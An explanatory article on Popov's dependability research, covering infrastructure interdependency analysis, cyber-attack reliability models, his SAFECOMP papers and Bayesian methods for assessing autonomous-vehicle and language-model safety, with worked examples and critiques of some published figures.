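Telephone exchanges need electricity, and grid operators need telecommunications to restore the supply after a fault, so a failure in either network can worsen problems in the other. In *Preliminary interdependency analysis* (2017), Robin Bloomfield, Popov and colleagues presented a method for estimating such risks. Bloomfield is a professor at the Centre and a founding partner of the consultancy Adelard, which had published a report on the method and its software jointly with the university in 2010.

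The analysis has two phases. In the first, analysts make a fairly quick survey of which infrastructures depend on which others. In the second, they model the networks to estimate whatever the assessor needs, such as the risk of a large outage or how critical one component is. They can begin with a very abstract model and add detail where the decision requires it.

An invented example shows how a dependency enters the calculation:

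1. A substation fails, and repairs take four hours on average.
2. The telephone exchange that it supplies switches to a battery, which lasts eight hours on average.
3. If the battery runs out first, the grid operator loses remote control of the substation and has to send a crew, who need another 12 hours on average.

If the chance that the repair finishes or the battery runs out in any given hour doesn't depend on how long each has already lasted, the battery runs out first in a third of outages. On average, it takes 2.7 hours for either the power to return or the battery to run out, and the outages in which the battery runs out first last 12 hours longer. The average outage is therefore 2.7 + 12/3, or about 6.7 hours, compared with the four hours an analyst would get by looking at the grid alone.

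By the same calculation, replacing the battery with one that lasts 24 hours on average would cut the average outage to about 5.1 hours. The team's software, PIA-FARA, supports "what if" questions like this for large networks, which have too many possible sequences of failures to work out by hand. The most detailed models combine random events with fixed engineering rules. For example, a simulation might make a power line fail at a random time, then calculate how the current shifts to the remaining lines and whether it overloads them.

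The results can only be as good as the survey in the first phase. If nobody mentions that an exchange depends on a particular substation, the model will treat the two as unrelated, and simulation will not correct the error. Figures such as battery life also need evidence, which may be scarce because severe outages are rare.

City, University of London said that the 2017 paper had "to some extent" informed a Royal Academy of Engineering report on cyber safety and resilience. Bloomfield was one of the report's reviewers.

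### Adding attackers to the model

From 2014 Popov, Oleksandr Netkachov and Kizito Salako published a series of papers on cyber-attacks against infrastructure, which differ from accidental faults because an attacker can choose when to strike. Their software included a simulation of an extended version of Nordic32, a standard test model of a power grid. In its account of this work, the university stresses the link between the computers and the equipment they control. An intrusion by itself harms nobody, so a model has to represent how a successful one makes the physical system less safe.

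In *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks*, Popov (2017) applied the question to the two-channel systems of his earlier research. Attacks are a particular threat to these systems because one attacker may take over both channels. Suppose attackers control each channel 1% of the time, and a channel always fails while they control it. If the attacks on the two channels are unrelated, attackers control both 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, so attacks make the system fail on about 1 demand in 10,000. If one attacker always takes over both channels together, attacks make it fail on about 1 in 100. The second program then adds no protection against attack, even if its accidental faults are completely different from the first program's.

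An assessor therefore needs to know something about the attacker as well as the software. This is difficult, because past attacks are a poor guide to what a capable attacker will do next. A model can still show which assumptions matter most and how bad the attacks would have to be to make the system unacceptable.

AQUAS dealt with the working practices behind such assessments. In 2018, Popov, Strigini and two co-authors described it as a project to bridge the gaps between safety and security processes. In many companies, separate teams handle the two, and a measure that helps one can harm the other. For example, encrypting the messages to a brake makes them harder to forge but may delay them. Engineers who discover the delay late in a project may have to redesign the system. "Co-engineering" is meant to get the two teams to examine such choices together while changes are still easy to make.

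### The e-Motor and the SAFECOMP papers

Popov had already combined safety and security in a 2015 paper for SAFECOMP, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security. The annual conference moves between European cities and was held in Naples in 2011, Delft in 2015 and Stockholm in 2025. The Centre works on the same subject, and several of Popov's colleagues have published at the conference.

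*Stochastic Modeling of Safety and Security of the e-Motor, an ASIL-D Device* concerns a component for road vehicles. ASIL D is the strictest of the four safety levels in ISO 26262, the international standard for vehicle electronics, and applies where a malfunction could easily kill someone. Popov built the model as a stochastic activity network, in which markers show the state of each part of the device, such as "working", "failed" or "under attack". Events move the markers after random delays, and the state of one part can change how likely an event is in another. A computer runs or solves the model to find how often the device reaches a dangerous state.

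Another invented example shows what a joint model can reveal. A motor controller develops a dangerous fault once in a million hours, and a monitor catches 99% of these faults, so the device becomes dangerous once in 100 million hours. If attackers disable the monitor 1% of the time, the danger almost doubles, even though they never touch the motor, because no faults are caught during that 1%. A safety team that ignored attacks would miss the increase, and a security team might miss it too, since the attack has no visible effect until an accidental fault occurs.

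His current profile lists two co-authors for the e-Motor paper, Koornneef and van Gulijk, but they were the editors of the conference volume. The older list kept by the Centre for Software Reliability correctly gives Popov as the only author. The same kind of error helps to identify some earlier papers, because the profile leaves out the conference but includes the editors of its proceedings among the authors. His SAFECOMP papers appear to be these:

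| Year | Subject | Co-authors | Evidence that it was at SAFECOMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | Choosing methods for design diversity | Strigini, Romanovsky | Names of the editors |
| 2000 | Bayesian assessment of fault-tolerant software | Littlewood, Strigini | Names of the editors |
| 2002 | Old safety systems upgraded with off-the-shelf components | None | Names of the editors |
| 2011 | Correlated failure rates in two-channel software that runs continuously | Manno | Stated on the profile |
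| 2014 | Impact of cyber-attacks on infrastructure | Netkachov, Salako | Book number of the workshop volume |
| 2015 | Safety and security of the e-Motor | None | Stated on the profile |
| 2015 | Structured arguments about the security of infrastructure | Netkachova, Bloomfield, Netkachov | Book number of the workshop volume |

The 2011 paper extended the diversity research to software that runs continuously, such as a controller, rather than only on demand. Popov returned to the subject of the 2002 paper in a 2013 journal article, again using Bayesian methods.

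Popov also served on SAFECOMP's programme committee, which reviews submitted papers, from 2015 to 2021. His profile lists committee work only up to the end of 2021, so he may have served since. It lists no post as chair or organiser of the conference.

Popov put similar effort into several conferences, including SAFECOMP. He served on the committee of ISSRE, the International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering, for eight years (2011, 2012 and 2016 to 2021), and on the committee of EDCC, the European Dependable Computing Conference, for two (2009 and 2014). He has published about as often at each of them as in SAFECOMP's main programme, and his profile lists no SAFECOMP paper after 2015. His colleague Peter Bishop has contributed to SAFECOMP more regularly. City Research Online lists Bishop's papers from at least seven SAFECOMP conferences between 1995 and 2024.

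Some of Popov's more influential work appeared at other conferences, including the first database study, at the International Conference on Dependable Systems and Networks. At ISSRE in 2010, he and Strigini examined fault injection, in which engineers plant faults in a system to see whether its defences catch them. Engineers already knew that planted faults may not resemble real ones, but Popov and Strigini showed more serious problems with using the results to estimate how well a system resists design faults. According to the university's 2021 submission, Intel Labs found this useful in its work on dependable autonomous vehicles.

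## How does he think the safety of autonomous vehicles and machine learning should be assessed?

Popov wants the safety case for a self-driving car to include a probability model that treats different driving conditions separately. He developed this view in response to "driving to safety", an approach that Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published in 2016. They calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive tens of millions of miles or more to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They measured safety by the probability of failure per mile (pfm), the chance that a vehicle has an accident in a given mile.

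In his April 2026 keynote, Popov objected that this calculation treats every mile as equally risky. A thousand miles on a quiet motorway in sunshine count for as much as a thousand in heavy rain. A manufacturer could therefore build up an impressive record on easy roads while learning little about how its vehicles handle harder ones.

### Separating the miles

In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2026) calls inference that treats all miles alike "black-box" and proposes a "white-box" alternative. The white-box method starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as road type and weather, in which the manufacturer claims the vehicle is safe. The idea grew partly out of his work on two-channel systems, where a single overall figure also leaves out important detail.

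The assessor divides the ODD into conditions that do not overlap, and then works in three steps:

1. A Dirichlet distribution describes the operational profile. It has one parameter *a* for each condition, and the expected share of miles in a condition is its *a* divided by the sum of them all. Each mile driven in a condition adds 1 to its parameter.
2. A Beta distribution describes the pfm in each condition. The miles and accidents recorded there update it by the same rule as for a pfd.
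3. The overall pfm is the sum of the pfms in the separate conditions, each multiplied by that condition's share of the miles.

In Popov's example, five cars of the same model each drive 100 miles without an accident, in an ODD with five conditions. The Dirichlet parameters start at 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10. Condition 1 is the most dangerous, and its pfm goes from Beta(2, 299) to Beta(2, 426). (His table misprints the last number as 326, but the mean beside it is correct.)

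| Condition | Miles driven | Expected share, before → after | Mean pfm, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 127 | 10% → 22.8% | 0.00664 → 0.00467 |
| 2 | 123 | 10% → 22.2% | 0.00249 → 0.00216 |
| 3 | 109 | 40% → 24.8% | 0.00133 → 0.00124 |
| 4 | 76 | 30% → 17.7% | 0.00200 → 0.00186 |
| 5 | 65 | 10% → 12.5% | 0.00249 → 0.00215 |
| Overall | 500 | | 0.00229 → 0.00245 |

Every condition looks safer after the test, but the overall pfm is higher because the cars spent far more of their time in the worst condition than the assessor had expected. Confidence that the pfm is at most 0.002 falls from 41% to 36%. Black-box inference from the same starting belief and the same 500 miles raises it from 41% to 56%.

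### How far the example carries

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on how weak the prior profile is. The Dirichlet parameters add up to 100, so the prior counts for only as much as 100 miles of driving, and 500 new miles outweigh it. If the same shares counted for as much as 10,000 miles, the expected share of condition 1 would rise only to 10.7%, and the overall pfm would fall to 0.00198. Popov accepts that the average profile of a large fleet may be stable, but he is more concerned about the early stages of deployment and about individual cars.

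The method also uses test miles to forecast future use. Two of the five cars drove 45 of their 100 miles in condition 1. If the testers picked those roads because they were difficult, the miles don't show where customers will drive. If the profile keeps its original shares, the overall pfm falls to 0.00195. Popov warns that the profile in testing may differ from the one after deployment. Because a white-box record includes the conditions, the assessor can at least substitute a better forecast. Being able to do this is a stronger argument for his method than the surprising rise in the table.

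Popov treats each mile's driving condition as an independent random draw. This exaggerates the evidence about the profile, since a car that joins a motorway usually stays on it for a while. He suggests modelling the car's route through the conditions instead. He also assumes that experience in one condition gives no information about the pfm in another, although a single fault in the software could cause accidents in several. He replies that black-box inference goes to the opposite extreme by counting a mile driven in one condition as if the car had driven it in all of them.

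The figures are invented, and a pfm of 0.00229 would mean an accident about every 440 miles. Popov found no public data that gave both miles and accidents by condition, so nobody has yet shown how much the choice of method matters for a real fleet.

### One car and its fleet

The method handles the profile and the accident risks separately, so the two can come from different data. In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, Popov (2025) proposes that each car record its own mix of conditions and take the pfm for each condition from the whole fleet. The manufacturer would add up the miles and accidents from every car and send the results back.

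In the accident-free example, car 1 drove only 7 of its 100 miles in the worst condition and car 3 drove 45. Combining fleet data with each car's own profile gives a mean pfm of 0.00189 for car 1 and 0.00257 for car 3, so the fleet average of 0.00245 is too high for car 1 and too low for car 3. An estimate for car 3 based only on its own 100 miles would be 0.00300, because those miles provide less evidence that the worst condition is safer than the prior suggests.

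A manufacturer could then warn the owners of cars whose use has become too risky, without recalling the whole fleet. It could also estimate the risk in a new region from the conditions it expects there. All of this requires cars to recognise which condition they are in, and Popov leaves the effect of recognition mistakes to later work.

### The dispute over conservative Bayesian inference

Popov's criticism extends to conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which colleagues at City, including Strigini, helped to develop for autonomous vehicles. In CBI, the assessor states only a confidence that the pfm meets some target and a lower bound on the pfm. CBI then uses the least favourable prior consistent with both.

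Popov applied CBI to his example with a 2.8% prior confidence that the pfm is at most 0.001 and a floor of 0.00001. After 500 accident-free miles, CBI left the confidence at 2.8%, while the white-box method reduced it to 2.3%, so CBI was slightly less cautious in this case. After two accidents, CBI cut the confidence to about 1 in 750,000, whereas an ordinary black-box update from the full prior would leave roughly 1%. (The paper prints 5.4% for the black-box update, the same figure as for no accidents, apparently by mistake.) In his keynote, Popov called CBI too "brittle" for practical use.

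Some of his figures are not a fair test of CBI. For a pfm of at most 0.003, he reports a confidence of 92.6% with CBI and 91.2% with the full prior. The CBI figure cannot be the higher one, because CBI takes the lowest confidence over a set of priors that includes the full one. He starts from an 82.1% belief that the pfm is at most 0.003, but then places all of that belief at 0.001. Placing it at 0.003, the least favourable value, leaves the confidence at 82.1%. This is still above the white-box figure of 76.3%, so his main point holds.

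CBI's guarantee applies only within its own statistical model, so its users can fairly say that it doesn't cover comparisons with a different model that uses more detailed data. They can also point out that, in this small example, somebody has to justify 15 numbers for the prior in Popov's method but only three for CBI. Confidence collapses after two accidents largely because one of those three, the floor, is set at 0.00001. Under the least favourable prior with that floor, a car that meets the target is so safe that two accidents in 500 miles are almost impossible, so the accidents count as near-proof that the car misses the target. Raising the floor to 0.0001 would make the final confidence almost 100 times higher, though still tiny.

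In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) make the general case for CBI on the grounds that a full prior is often hard to justify. They claim only that an assessor with the stated beliefs could have held the least favourable prior, not that anyone should hold it.

Their own results include a collapse in confidence like the one Popov found. They consider a safety monitor, a component that checks a vehicle's driving decisions and intervenes when they look dangerous. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the assessor sets a floor only for the combined probability of these failures, and knows which kind occurred, one failure reduces confidence in the monitor to zero and later successes cannot restore it. This is because the least favourable prior can then be one in which a good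 monitor never raises a false alarm, for example, so a single false alarm proves that the monitor is not good. Confidence can recover if the assessor sets a separate floor for each kind of failure.

This answers part of Popov's criticism by showing that adding another justified belief can reduce some of the extreme pessimism. It does not answer his objection about driving conditions, because Salako and Muhammad apply their model to one "operational slice" at a time, such as dry urban driving by day, and assume a stable profile within it. An assessor would still have to combine the slices as the share of driving in each one changes. A possible compromise is to use CBI within each condition and Popov's weighting across conditions.

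### What Waymo's miles can show

In the keynote, Popov described the distance that autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety as prohibitively long. He also noted that Waymo, the US robotaxi company, had reported 56.7 million miles through January 2025, which somewhat weakens the objection that collecting road evidence is infeasible.

As Popov noted, Waymo compared its crash rates over that distance with human benchmarks, and it claims to be safer than a human driver. A fleet that size has enough of the more common kinds of crash for such a comparison, but deaths are much rarer. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. That is more than five times the distance Waymo had reported. This simple calculation assumes that the car stays the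 same, but its software would probably change along the way.

Popov's objection to averages still applies, because a crash rate for the whole fleet could hide a weakness in one uncommon condition, such as roadworks on a motorway, which a separate record for that condition might reveal. Before its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, a company also has to decide whether to put them on the road, so it needs other evidence.

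### Testing on difficult scenarios

Much of the industry relies on scenario-based testing, in which engineers put the vehicle through selected difficult situations, often in a simulator. Popov doubts that a limited set of scenarios can cover the risks on the road. He also asks what safety claim such tests would support and with what confidence, since a few tests can give only low confidence.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou (a former doctoral student of Popov's) and colleagues, including Popov and Strigini, turned these doubts into research questions in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025). They ask when testers may stop, how much risk remains, whether difficult scenarios always improve safety more than easier ones, and how a simulator's realism affects the answer.

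They showed that neither scenario-based testing nor ordinary driving is always better at finding faults. Suppose a fault causes a failure in 1% of the scenarios of one class, and testers spread 1,000 tests evenly over 100 classes. They run ten tests in the affected class and have about a 10% chance of finding the fault. A car that meets 1,000 scenarios in ordinary driving has a 1% chance of revealing the fault if the affected class makes up 0.1% of those scenarios, but an 86% chance if it makes up 20%. Scenario-based testing is better for rare dangers, provided the testers have thought of the right class.

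The researchers propose judging a simulator by whether a vehicle's estimated failure rate in simulation is close to its rate on real roads. In their invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The assessor wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points, but the data give only 83%, so the simulator fails the check. Zhao and colleagues warn that passing would prove little if failures were very rare, because a small sample of real driving would probably contain none. In the keynote Popov favoured combining road driving, test tracks and simulation, but said he knew of no work on how to do this in a way that limits the risk of overlooking important scenarios.

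### Machine learning inside the vehicle

Popov pointed out that software components that learn from data often have no formal specification and may change when developers retrain them, so engineers cannot examine them in the usual way. He regards safety as a property of the whole system, and objects to judging a component such as perception separately from the vehicle and traffic around it.

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), Popov, Strigini and colleagues built a model of this kind with three researchers at Intel in Germany. The vehicle is always in one of eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is driving fast (above 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h), and whether it is braking. Braking represents a hazard on the road, and accidents can happen only while the vehicle is braking. The vehicle may overlook the hazard, notice it late,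 or notice it in time and still respond wrongly.

The researchers estimated how often vehicles move between the eight states from a private dataset of human driving. They had no data for some of the failure rates and tried a range of assumed values. The results are the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of continuous driving:

| What can fail | Assumed value | Chance of a serious accident |
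| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception, in any hazard | 0.001 per hazard | 0.001 |
| Driving policy, in any hazard | a failure rate of 0.00001 | 0.012 |

The driving policy here includes both manoeuvre planning and the safety monitors. Popov and colleagues concluded that safety is far more sensitive to the driving policy than to perception, and wrote that policy failures make accidents two orders of magnitude more likely. But their own figures give a factor of 12 for serious accidents. The comparison is also uneven, because one input is a probability per hazard and the other is a rate over time. In this experiment, overlooking a hazard causes an accident only if the vehicle then fails to recover, whereas a policy failure leads directly to one.

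An earlier, simpler version of the model in Popov's keynote helps explain why the driving policy must be so reliable. In that version, a new hazard arose about every 18 seconds of normal driving, or well over a million times in 9,100 hours. If one in a million correctly detected hazards still led to an accident, the chance of at least one accident in that time would be about 0.8.

The researchers thought that their results compared unfavourably with human drivers, but the comparison depends on what counts as serious. At 60 km/h, the 0.012 in the table is one serious accident per 45 million kilometres. For human drivers, they give "several millions" of kilometres between injuries and hundreds of millions between deaths, so the model's figure falls between the two. The model also leaves out accidents that even perfect automation could not prevent. It is more useful for deciding where to improve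 a design. With equal failure rates, for example, overlooked hazards caused the most serious accidents in fast driving between intersections, so the researchers would improve perception there first.

Popov has also applied reliability methods to large language models. His keynote lists *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, which he, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and four others published in 2026. Imprecise probability uses a set of priors instead of one, so it gives a range of estimates. If a model fails on 5 of 100 tasks, for example, the expected failure probability is 3% with the prior Beta(1, 99) and 5.5% with Beta(1, 9). An assessor who cannot justify choosing one prior over the other would report both ends of the range.
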